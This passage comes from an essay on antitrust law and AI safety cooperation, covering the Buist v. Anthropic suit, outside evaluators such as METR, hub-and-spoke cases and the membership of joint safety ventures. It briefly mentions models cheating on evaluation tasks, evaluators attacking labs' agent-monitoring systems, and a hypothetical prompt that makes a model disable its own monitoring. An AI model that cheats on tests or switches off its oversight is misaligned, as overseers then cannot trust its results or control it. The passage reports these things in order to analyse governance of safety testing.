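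The carmakers' research also produced results that Real called "less than spectacular". He noted that Chrysler had insisted on changing the engine while others preferred separate devices, and he thought some companies had used the agreement for selfish ends. Outside inventors seem to have put more pressure on the industry than the joint programme did. W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry developed exhaust controls, which the carmakers rejected in favour of two systems of their own. Labs that pool their safety research should therefore also do some research of their own and leave outsiders free to compete with them.

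### Buist v. Anthropic

The four consumers suing in *Buist v. Anthropic* make a similar argument about the models themselves. They sued in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs are Florida attorneys Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, lawyer Cheyenne Hunt and California resident Christine Bullock, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They seek treble damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

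The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down on its own for safety's sake. In the complaint, quoted by AP, they object that the labs took a "shortcut" and chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". A lab that slows down alone has to justify the decision to customers who could leave, but if all four slow down together, customers have nowhere better to go. The complaint doesn't claim that the labs' safety fears are fake, and the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

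The complaint treats the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer, and the other companies' public replies as acceptance. It also uses Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. As Stan points out, it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. Amodei asked the government to mediate or to permit certain safety conversations, which sounds more like a proposal for future talks than an offer that rivals could accept immediately. The reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also ambiguous. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". This could have meant better testing rather than slower development. Asking for a waiver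 is weak evidence of guilt, because a careful company would ask before acting. The plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests.

The plaintiffs will also struggle to prove harm. They need to show that the models improved more slowly than they would have without the pact, and work out what the lost improvement was worth to a monthly subscriber. According to AP, the plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would reduce the value of subscriptions. A threatened loss can support an injunction, but plaintiffs can recover damages only for a loss that has already happened.

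The complaint alleges that the coordination began to take shape months before September, citing a July 2026 statement signed by senior employees of several labs. But in August FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models coming out almost every week (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). His remarks make it hard to argue that any pact was already slowing the market that summer.

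The case would be much stronger if the plaintiffs obtained notes from the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that showed a promise to delay a model. A court might then apply the per se rule, and under *Professional Engineers* the labs could not defend the promise by arguing that faster competition was dangerous.

The court does not appear to have ruled on *Buist* by early December 2026. In a separate class action by ChatGPT users, a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That suit concerned Microsoft's cloud contract with OpenAI, so the ruling offers little evidence of how *Buist* will end, though it shows that a court can dismiss paying subscribers' antitrust claims before trial.

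### Whether customers choose models for safety

The *Buist* plaintiffs assume that competition makes labs more responsible. The July statement they rely on suggests otherwise, because its signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the signers are right, a lab that takes more time over safety loses customers. Lab employees who want government help have some reason to stress this pressure, but they also see it firsthand.

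The best evidence that labs compete on safety would be contracts in which a customer paid more for a safer model, or sales records showing that customers switched after a bad test result. Very little of this is public. Hua and Belfield argue that responsible development is an essential part of competition in AI, but their argument is about how the market works and does not measure what customers buy. Ferguson's evidence of healthy competition was the pace of new releases, which shows that labs compete on new models but does not show that they compete on safety.

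Labs pay attention to how safe each other's models are. OpenAI, for example, compared Claude's answers on subjects such as self-harm with those of its own models. A company that expected to lose customers over bad answers would make such a comparison, but so would one that only wanted to avoid harm or a scandal.

Some safe behaviour can drive customers away. The Claude models refused many factual questions in the 2025 tests, so a customer who needed factual answers might well have preferred o3.

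The car industry offers one hopeful sign. Real noted that by 1973, lawyers for the states suing the carmakers conceded that the companies were "now competing like crazy". The decree had ended the old agreement, but Congress had also passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers a reason to compete on pollution control because they could no longer sell new cars that didn't meet much stricter limits.

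A similar mix of rules and competition could work for AI. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) warns of a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards. It proposes a common minimum standard and a market that rewards companies for exceeding it. An agreement among labs to do no more than the minimum would defeat this plan.

Pooled research is most likely to weaken competition when it covers protections that customers already pay for, especially if each lab could have kept most of the benefit of its own research. The risk is smaller for research on preventing bioweapons or loss of control, because customers offer little reward for it and one lab's findings are often useful to the others.

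Joint testing can strengthen competition on safety if the labs publish the results. A hospital cannot easily find out which of two models is more likely to leak a patient's record. If both labs run the same test and publish their scores, the hospital can choose the safer model, and the lab with the worse score has a reason to improve its model.

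## Outside evaluators that work for several labs

Outside evaluators already test models from competing labs with their own methods, so a hospital comparing the safety of two models need not rely on the labs' tests of each other. This keeps the rivals' engineers apart, but one small organization may know what three or four competitors are about to sell. In older antitrust cases, outsiders in a similar position passed promises between companies, which didn't need to speak to each other directly.

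### What the evaluators see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at all of these companies except Amazon and learned how the companies used them in-house, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Each company received a private report, and METR published another on the industry as a whole, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

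METR has looked especially closely at Anthropic and OpenAI. The table draws on METR's *Updates*, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and its summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests (METR, 2026).

| METR's work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model before release | Claude Opus 5.5 (published September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (published June 2026) |
| Three weeks of attacks on the system that monitors the lab's own AI agents | Published March 2026 | Published October 2026, with a Redwood Research employee |
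| Confidential material | Passages cut from a public risk report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model's raw reasoning, reports of internal incidents, answers to a questionnaire |

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, also ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2024 CAISI, under an earlier name, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before release.

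Donors pay for most of METR's work, and taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses their models extensively for free. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

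Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the labs pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one lab. But if the labs jointly decided what to pay evaluators, they would be doing what the carmakers allegedly did in limiting their payments for outside patents. An independent board should choose the evaluators and set the fees.

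The labs have considerable control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and its contracts treat a model's output as confidential until the model is public. METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

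### The rim that joins the competitors

A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competitors that they form or run through a common outside party. The outside party is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. In a 1946 case about fraudulent housing loans, the Supreme Court refused to treat a broker's many clients as members of a single conspiracy, because most of them had no connection to each other except the broker.

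The rim matters because courts judge an agreement among competitors far more harshly than a competitor's contract with an outsider. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described a hub-and-spoke conspiracy as "simply a collection of vertical and horizontal agreements" and explained that courts analyse each kind separately. Courts apply the rule of reason to vertical agreements, which link companies at different levels of a supply chain, while horizontal agreements, which link competitors, may be illegal per se.

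A plaintiff rarely has a document in which the competitors promise each other anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the main evidence was a letter that the manager of a dominant Texas cinema chain sent to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. He demanded that they stop supplying their best films to later-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed the films in double bills. The distributors largely complied in the chain's main cities.

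The government had no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the letter. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement anyway, because each knew the others had received the same demand. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the rest, but all could profit if they complied together. The Court held that it was enough that they took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

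The hub took a more active part in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000). Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of the toys in the United States and was worried about warehouse clubs such as Costco. It persuaded at least ten toy makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, to stop selling the clubs the same individual toys it stocked. The toy makers did not want to give up sales to the fast-growing clubs while their competitors kept selling to them, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between the toy makers. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that several of the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other.

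In *United States v. Apple* (2015), five big publishers each signed a separate contract with the hub, Apple. Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, which the publishers thought too cheap. Apple was about to open a bookstore and offered them similar terms. They could set their own prices, up to caps of $12.99 or $14.99 for most bestsellers, but if a book sold for less elsewhere, they had to match that price in Apple's store. This gave them a strong reason to make Amazon let them set its prices too. None wanted to confront Amazon alone, and Apple kept each informed of how many others had signed. The Second Circuit held that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy.

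Labs therefore cannot avoid liability just by signing separate contracts with a common evaluator. A court would ask whether each lab's promise depended on the other labs' promises.

### Shared software and shared secrets

Recent cases about pricing software are closer to what evaluators do, because the outsider sells a service and collects confidential data to provide it. In *Gibson*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same software from Cendyn. The software recommended room prices, and Cendyn claimed in its marketing that customers accepted 90 percent of the recommendations.

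On appeal the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and argued instead that the separate licences together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in August 2025. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire to find out what guests want. The hotels may all act on the same advice, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The judges said in a footnote that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

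The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reported. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling wrongly exempts shared pricing software from the rule of reason. But *Gibson*, like *Aya*, still binds federal trial judges in the labs' home state.

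Hotel guests in Atlantic City had more success with a similar complaint. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived their suit, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, against casino hotels that used Cendyn's software. The guests allege that the software pooled the hotels' private prices and occupancy figures, according to Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026). The court decided only that the case could go on, so the guests have not proved this. Alston & Bird (2026) sees the greatest risk where competitors share private information through the software and usually follow its recommendations.

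Private data was also central to the government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to set rents in daily operation or train its software on data from active leases. According to the Justice Department, it also may not host discussions among landlords based on private data, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. A court approved the deal in May 2026, though the summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval preliminary. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) notes that a separate tenant suit in Tennessee survived a motion to dismiss.

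An evaluator that tells a lab how its model fails threatens competition much less than software that recommends rents to landlords. The two become more alike if the evaluator starts recommending when labs should launch their models.

### Four ways to work for competing labs

*Gibson* protects labs that separately hire an evaluator that uses the same method for all of them, even if each lab knows that the others have hired it. Governments also want common methods, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States and the United Kingdom, is trying to develop them. The antitrust risk grows if the labs agree to use only one evaluator, because a rejected evaluator could sue over a boycott.

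Publishing comparable scores is also low-risk, and it helps customers. METR's staff may say publicly that one lab's model outperformed another's on a given type of task. The labs learn each other's scores this way, but the public learns them too. An evaluator should still publish only after a model's release, so that competitors don't learn about the model early.

The scores also need explaining. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. A lab that persuaded the evaluator to count a rival's cheating differently from its own could mislead the market.

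The third case is an evaluator that tells Lab A what Lab B is about to release. For example, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. A competitor that had heard this before the launch would have felt less pressure to hurry. But if Lab B doesn't know about the leak, it hasn't agreed to anything, and as the victim it can sue the evaluator for breach of contract.

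But if both labs know that the evaluator passes such news in both directions and keep supplying it, they have at least a tacit agreement to exchange information. That agreement can break the law even without a promise about launches. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who gave each other their latest prices on request, although they had not agreed to charge the same price.

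In the last case, the evaluator will approve a model only if every lab agrees to the same delay. This is very close to *Toys "R" Us*, because each lab gives up sales on the understanding that its competitors will too. A court could treat the arrangement as an output restraint and apply the per se rule. The evaluator would also be liable, as Apple was. Each member of an antitrust conspiracy can owe the full treble damages and has no right to make the others contribute. On a proven loss of $50 million, METR could owe $150 million, about twice the $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026.

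An evaluator can ask for time without organizing a joint delay. It could announce that it needs 30 days with any model and won't endorse a model if it gets less time. Each lab can then decide for itself whether the endorsement is worth the wait. If all of them wait, they have probably acted in parallel rather than by agreement. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against guitar makers that had adopted similar advertising policies under pressure from the same large retailer, because each maker had its own reason to keep that retailer happy.

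A court can start to infer an agreement among the labs when each lab knows that the evaluator has asked the others for the same promise, and when keeping that promise makes sense only if the others keep it too. The inference becomes much stronger if the evaluator tells the labs which of them have accepted. An evaluator should never tell Lab A "Lab B will wait if you do", however good the reason for waiting.

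### Safeguards and their cost

METR already has strict secrecy rules, which it describes in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. It tells staff not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because doing so reveals information by elimination. It also bars them from betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

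METR designed these rules to prevent leaks, but they would also help the labs in an antitrust case. Separate staff are the most useful safeguard, and the hardest for a small evaluator to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. An evaluator may have only one or two people who know how to attack a lab's monitoring system. The evaluator could make them wait a few months before working for a competitor, but this would leave fewer people to find faults.

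The evaluator should also report a model's results only to the lab that owns it. Industry-wide findings should combine results so that nobody can identify a lab, which is difficult with so few labs. If four labs average 60 and Lab A knows that it scored 80, it can work out that the other three averaged about 53. With two labs and the same average, it would know that its rival scored exactly 40.

Federal guidelines on health care once accepted price surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data behind any figure. The agencies withdrew them in 2023. Frontier labs would have trouble meeting these conditions anyway, and a lab may replace its latest model before the three months are up.

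Each lab must also make its own release decisions. It should record its reasons without referring to the plans of the evaluator's other clients.

An evaluator's duty of confidentiality to one lab can leave another lab's model less safe. Suppose an evaluator finds that a simple prompt makes Lab A's unreleased model disable its own monitoring, and suspects that Lab B's model has the same fault. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, an assessor may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI and may not disclose it to others. Read strictly, such terms in Lab A's contract would stop the evaluator from warning Lab B, or even from adding the prompt to its tests of Lab B's model. The fault could then remain until someone else finds it.

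Antitrust law does not require so much secrecy. Lab B would learn very little about how to compete with Lab A from a technical warning that leaves out launch dates and general performance. The labs could let the evaluator use what it learns about a type of fault when testing any model, and warn other developers after giving the owner of the model where it found the fault a few days' notice. Lab B might guess where the warning came from, but fixing a serious fault is worth that risk. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* likewise recommends that security concerns should not hinder evaluations that matter for safety.

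OpenAI has promised clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents in outside tests. Writing them would be a good opportunity to settle when an evaluator may warn a competitor.

### When the evaluator is a government

Nobody can sue a federal institute under the Sherman Act, which gives it a clear advantage over METR. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the Postal Service was outside the antitrust laws because it was part of the federal government. But this protection does not cover the companies that an agency brings together.

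In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence because Congress had not given those officials the power to grant immunity. If CAISI invited the labs to a meeting and they all promised to hold back their next models for 60 days, the labs would be relying on much the same argument.

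A company that obeys a government order has not agreed to anything with its competitors. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld rent control in Berkeley, California, because the city had imposed the limits on its own. Landlords who agreed among themselves to fix the same rents would have broken the law. Labs that want a common delay without the antitrust risk therefore need a government with the authority to require one. They may ask for the requirement together, since the law generally protects joint requests to the government.

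A government evaluator should still keep each lab's secrets from the other labs, because Lab A can misuse Lab B's plans just as easily if it learns them from an official.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Since few organizations can examine a frontier lab in depth, two or three auditors may end up serving all the labs.

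Sharing an auditor would not by itself suggest a conspiracy. Each lab would have an obvious reason to hire one, and large competitors often share financial auditors. Ernst & Young, for example, has audited Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. An annual company audit also need not delay the release of any particular model, so labs would be less tempted to coordinate launches than if each model were tested before release.

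But the Illinois law would not protect labs that used the audits to coordinate. Private companies acting under a state policy are immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct. A duty to hire an auditor does not amount to a policy of letting labs agree on release dates. If every lab told its auditor that it would delay a model provided the others did, the labs could not use the Illinois law as a defence.

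The auditors could also break antitrust law, because they compete with each other for the labs' business. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* includes a commitment to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. Apollo can keep that commitment on its own by refusing to do cheap, careless work. But if the auditors agreed not to compete on price in order to protect quality, they would be relying on an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

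## Who must be admitted to a joint venture

An outside evaluator can work for every lab, but labs that run a joint project themselves must decide which competitors to admit. They can usually exclude anyone, much as a single lab may refuse a rival access to its model. The main exception is when competitors jointly control something other companies need to compete.

### The railway terminals at St. Louis

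The exception comes from a railroad case. Twenty-four railroads met at St. Louis, but none ran through the city. To cross the Mississippi, a train had to use one of two bridges or a ferry, and the short tracks that linked them to the main lines. Three independent systems once provided this service, but starting in 1889 a group of railroads bought all three. Fourteen railroads eventually owned the combined system, and each could veto any new owner.

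In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the Supreme Court held that a group of railroads broke the Sherman Act through their joint control of the city's rail terminals. The Court accepted that companies may ordinarily share a terminal and keep others out, because the others can build their own. At St. Louis they could not, because steep hills and a crowded valley left little room for new tracks and few railroads could afford their own bridge. The owners apparently let other railroads use the terminals for the same charges they paid themselves, but their contracts did not oblige them to continue.

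The government wanted to break up the terminal system, but the Supreme Court preferred to keep it if the owners opened it to other railroads. They had to offer any existing or future railroad joint ownership on fair terms, or use of the terminals on nearly the same terms if it did not want a share. The trial court would settle disputes, and would break up the system if the owners did not agree to such a plan.

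### The Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative that collects news for its members, which in the 1940s included more than 1,200 newspapers. Members had to give AP their local news and could not sell it to anyone else. AP's rules also kept its own reports from nonmembers.

A newspaper that did not compete with a member of the Associated Press (AP) could join without paying anything. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership. It also had to let that member buy any news service to which it had exclusive rights, and pay 10 percent of the fees AP had collected from members in its field since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, the payment came to $1,432,142.73.

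AP's rules were once stricter. Members could originally veto a competitor's admission outright, until the highest court in Illinois ruled against AP. AP then reorganised in New York and let members protest against an applicant, and the other members could override a protest only by a four-fifths vote. It adopted the majority vote and the fee in 1942, after the Justice Department had begun to investigate.

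In *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court condemned AP's rules without a trial because their wording showed that they would hold back competitors. AP argued that its members could share their work with whomever they chose. Justice Hugo Black replied that one publisher may do so, but that more than a thousand may not combine to keep news from their rivals. The Court also rejected AP's argument that other agencies sold news and some newspapers managed without AP, because a plaintiff need not prove that what is withheld is indispensable. AP members accounted for about 83 percent of the circulation of English-language daily newspapers, and papers outside AP were likely to be at a disadvantage.

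The trial court's judgment, *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al*, was narrower than this reasoning might suggest.

| Subject | What the court ordered | What AP could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Cancelled the rules that let members hinder a competitor's application | Restrict membership for other reasons, if local competitors had no say and AP ignored the effect on competition |
| News for nonmembers | Barred AP and its members from agreeing to withhold news | Ask the court to lift the ban once AP had changed its admission rules |
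| Exclusive contract with the Canadian Press | Cancelled the exclusive terms | Ask the court to lift this ban too |
| Purchase of Wide World Photos | Nothing, because the court dismissed this part of the case | Keep the company |

The government appealed because it wanted a permanent ban on the exclusive terms, but the Supreme Court left the judgment unchanged. Justice William Douglas stressed that the judgment "does not direct Associated Press to serve all applicants". He left open what would happen if AP stopped admitting new members.

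Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority's result partly because a democracy needs news from many sources, an argument that would not carry over easily to jailbreak tests. But Black's majority opinion treated publishers like sellers of food or steel, so labs should not count on being treated differently from publishers. Justice Owen Roberts dissented because he thought people who pay reporters together should be able to keep the reports for themselves, whether there are two of them or a thousand.

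### The stock exchange and the stationers

In February 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its member firms to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas brokerages founded by Harold Silver. The brokerages needed the lines to get prices quickly. Silver asked repeatedly for an explanation and travelled to New York, but the Exchange refused to give one. He said one of his firms soon stopped operating.

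The Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that the Exchange and its members had carried out a group boycott, which would normally be illegal per se. A 1934 statute required the Exchange to police its members. That duty might have excused the boycott, but it did not because the Exchange had issued its order without notice or a hearing.

Lower courts took this to mean that any venture must give a member a fair hearing before expelling it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading. About 100 office-supply shops bought their stock through a cooperative, which expelled Pacific without giving a reason. Pacific could still buy at the same price but lost an annual rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year as a member. The cooperative later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific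 believed the other shops were punishing it for running its own wholesale business.

The Court said that antitrust law does not itself require a hearing. It refused to apply the per se rule unless Pacific could show that the cooperative had "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". Without that proof, the rule of reason applied. The Court added that giving a false reason for the expulsion would count against the cooperative, and that a venture that deals with a competitor on much worse terms might be as guilty as one that refuses to deal at all.

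The word "essential" seems to conflict only slightly with the *Associated Press* decision. AP had market power, which can be enough under the 1985 test to expose a venture to the per se rule. A company may also need something to compete effectively even if it can survive without it.

### Questions for a safety venture

Labs that plan a joint safety project can turn these cases into four questions:

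1. Do the members together have market power? If not, a rejected company will find it very hard to win.
2. Do other labs need what the venture produces in order to compete? A secret test that large customers demand is much closer to AP's news than a shared reading list is.
3. Do the admission rules serve the venture's purpose? The venture should be able to explain each rule without mentioning the applicant's effect on members' sales.
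4. Can outsiders get the results without joining, by licence or publication? At St. Louis, the owners had to offer access as well as ownership.

A venture of leading labs will usually do badly on the first question, so the other three matter more.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, according to Just Security: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is the most obvious absentee. A September 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support safety research and have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

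Together, the members almost certainly have market power, but a lab can compete without joining them, as SpaceXAI does. The Forum also publishes reports that any developer can read. The members' private warnings about distillation are more likely to draw complaints. A lab that doesn't receive them cannot see which accounts and networks have been copying its competitors' models, so it may take longer to notice that they are copying its own.

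The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules mostly fit its purpose. A group that studies the most capable models can reasonably ask its members to have some experience with them. The capability test is less strict than it sounds, because the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Because the field moves quickly, a developer can be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. The demand for a "proven commitment to AI safety" is vaguer, and a rejected applicant could call it a pretext.

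The Forum's board is made up of its members' representatives. If they vote on applications, they have much the same conflict of interest as AP's members had. Judge Learned Hand noted in the AP case that even members with no stake in an application "will not feel free to judge" it on its merits, because each might one day want the others' help against a competitor. The conflict is more direct at the Forum because a new frontier lab would compete with nearly every member. The Forum could have independent people decide on applications and adopt the AP judgment's rule that they must ignore the effect on competition.

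SpaceXAI could probably make a reasonable application to the Forum. In September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which lists the company as xAI. Signing does not prove that it has a good safety record. But SpaceXAI is not known to have applied, and it would struggle to complain unless the Forum had refused it.

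Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA works under the same securities statute that gave the New York Stock Exchange its possible excuse. The labs' private body could face harder questions because it would have no such statute to rely on.

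A lab that lost customers because the new body would not approve its model could cite a 1961 case. The Supreme Court let a heater maker sue a gas association for refusing to approve its product, because gas companies would not supply gas to unapproved heaters. Some smaller developers already distrust the leading labs' plans. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) points to criticism from Cohere, a competitor. The new body should therefore test any developer's model on the same terms, member or not.

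### Three applicants

Suppose the three largest labs jointly red-team their unreleased models, and three other developers apply to join.

A joint safety venture can probably turn down a startup with 20 employees and a small model for lawyers, because the startup has no frontier model to test and few staff to contribute. But the startup's customers may want proof that its model resists the attacks the venture tests, so the labs should license the attack prompts to it at a reasonable price or publish them. If the startup has unusually good testers, the venture would lose their help by judging applicants only on model size.

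The second applicant is a large competitor that has twice released models without the tests it had promised. A written rule that members must complete their promised tests serves the venture's purpose, provided it also applies to the three founders. If a founder has broken the same promise and remains a member, the rule will look like an excuse to exclude a competitor. The labs should base a refusal on the risk to the venture, such as the risk that the applicant might leak other members' secrets, and not on the danger its products pose to customers.

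Although antitrust law does not require a hearing, the labs should give this applicant their reasons and a chance to reply. That would make it harder to accuse them of hiding their motives. They should also consider admitting it only for tests of its own model. Models whose developers test too little most need outside testing, and the applicant would learn nothing about the founders' models.

The third applicant is a Chinese developer. It might well pass the Forum's capability test, since foreign models now lag American ones by only four to six months, according to testimony by the Forum's Chris Meserole. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would not stop it from joining a research venture, and China's Ant Group is one of the 305 members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which works on common standards for AI agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). But sharing a technical standard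 is much less risky than sharing an unreleased model.

The labs have strong reasons to refuse if they suspect this developer of distillation. Just Security reports that a White House official has accused one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Export controls could also make it illegal to give the developer access. A rule against all Chinese companies is harder to connect to the venture's purpose than a security standard for all applicants, though the chip consortium SEMATECH began with only American members. The developer may have little basis for an antitrust suit in any case, because US antitrust law mainly protects competition in American markets.

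### When everyone joins

The labs could avoid these disputes by admitting every serious developer, but if they all rely on one joint programme, there may be nobody outside it looking for the faults it misses. For this reason, the agencies' withdrawn guidelines called for at least three independent research efforts to remain outside a venture.

The St. Louis case shows how admitting a competitor can reduce competition. The Rock Island railroad tried to get its own route into the city by buying the ferry company. The terminals' owners bid against it, then settled by making it a joint owner. Rock Island handed over its ferry shares, and the last independent system disappeared. The Supreme Court thought the three separate systems involved some needless duplication, but they had given railroads and their customers a choice.

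Exclusion can also encourage competing ventures. The trial judges in the AP case found that AP's refusal to serve nonmembers had to some extent helped other news agencies grow, although AP's other restrictions had held them back. A lab that cannot join the largest safety venture might start another one with different methods. Two competing ventures would probably find more faults than one that includes every lab.

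A duty to share can also discourage labs from funding research, because each would rather wait and join after a project succeeds. Suppose four labs each put $10 million into a project that has a one-in-four chance of producing a better way to detect deception. A fifth lab waits, knowing that it can join later for an equal share of the cost, $8 million. It pays only if the project succeeds, so its expected cost is $2 million, compared with $9.5 million for each founder.

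A higher entry fee would solve this. If the fifth lab had to pay the founders $32 million after a success, each of the five would have an expected cost of $8 million. A court might be suspicious of such a large fee, given what AP charged, but AP charged only applicants that competed with its members, and the trial court found that the fee was meant to compensate those members for stronger competition. The labs should charge every latecomer on the same basis and keep records of what the research cost and how likely it was to fail.

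### Publication and its limits

If a joint venture publishes its tests and findings, outsiders have much less reason to fight over membership. A startup that can download the tests does not need to join, and it would struggle to prove that the venture had shut it out. Independent researchers can check the published work and try other approaches, so the venture can stay small and still share its findings.

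If the venture publishes its results, a lab outside the venture can wait and use them without paying. This matters little for tests that the founders need anyway. For expensive research, licensing the results for a reasonable fee may be better, because outsiders still get them and the founders recover some of their costs.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that gets several models to explain how to make a virus deadlier. The labs could instead send the prompt privately to every developer whose model might be affected and who can keep the prompt secure, including developers outside the venture.

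Some tests are too dangerous to give to outsiders even in private. The venture could run these tests on an outsider's model, charge what it charges its members, and report the results only to the model's developer. The Supreme Court ordered a similar arrangement in the St. Louis terminal case, letting railroads use the terminals without owning them. But a developer may not want its competitors' staff to examine its unreleased model, so an independent evaluator should run the tests.

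## MCC and SEMATECH as computer-industry research consortia

In the 1980s, American computer and chip makers set up two large research ventures and had to decide who could join, what members would pay and who could use the results. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) did long-range computer research, but its members made little use of that research. SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", worked on better ways to make chips, and its members kept paying for the work after the government stopped funding it.

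### How MCC began

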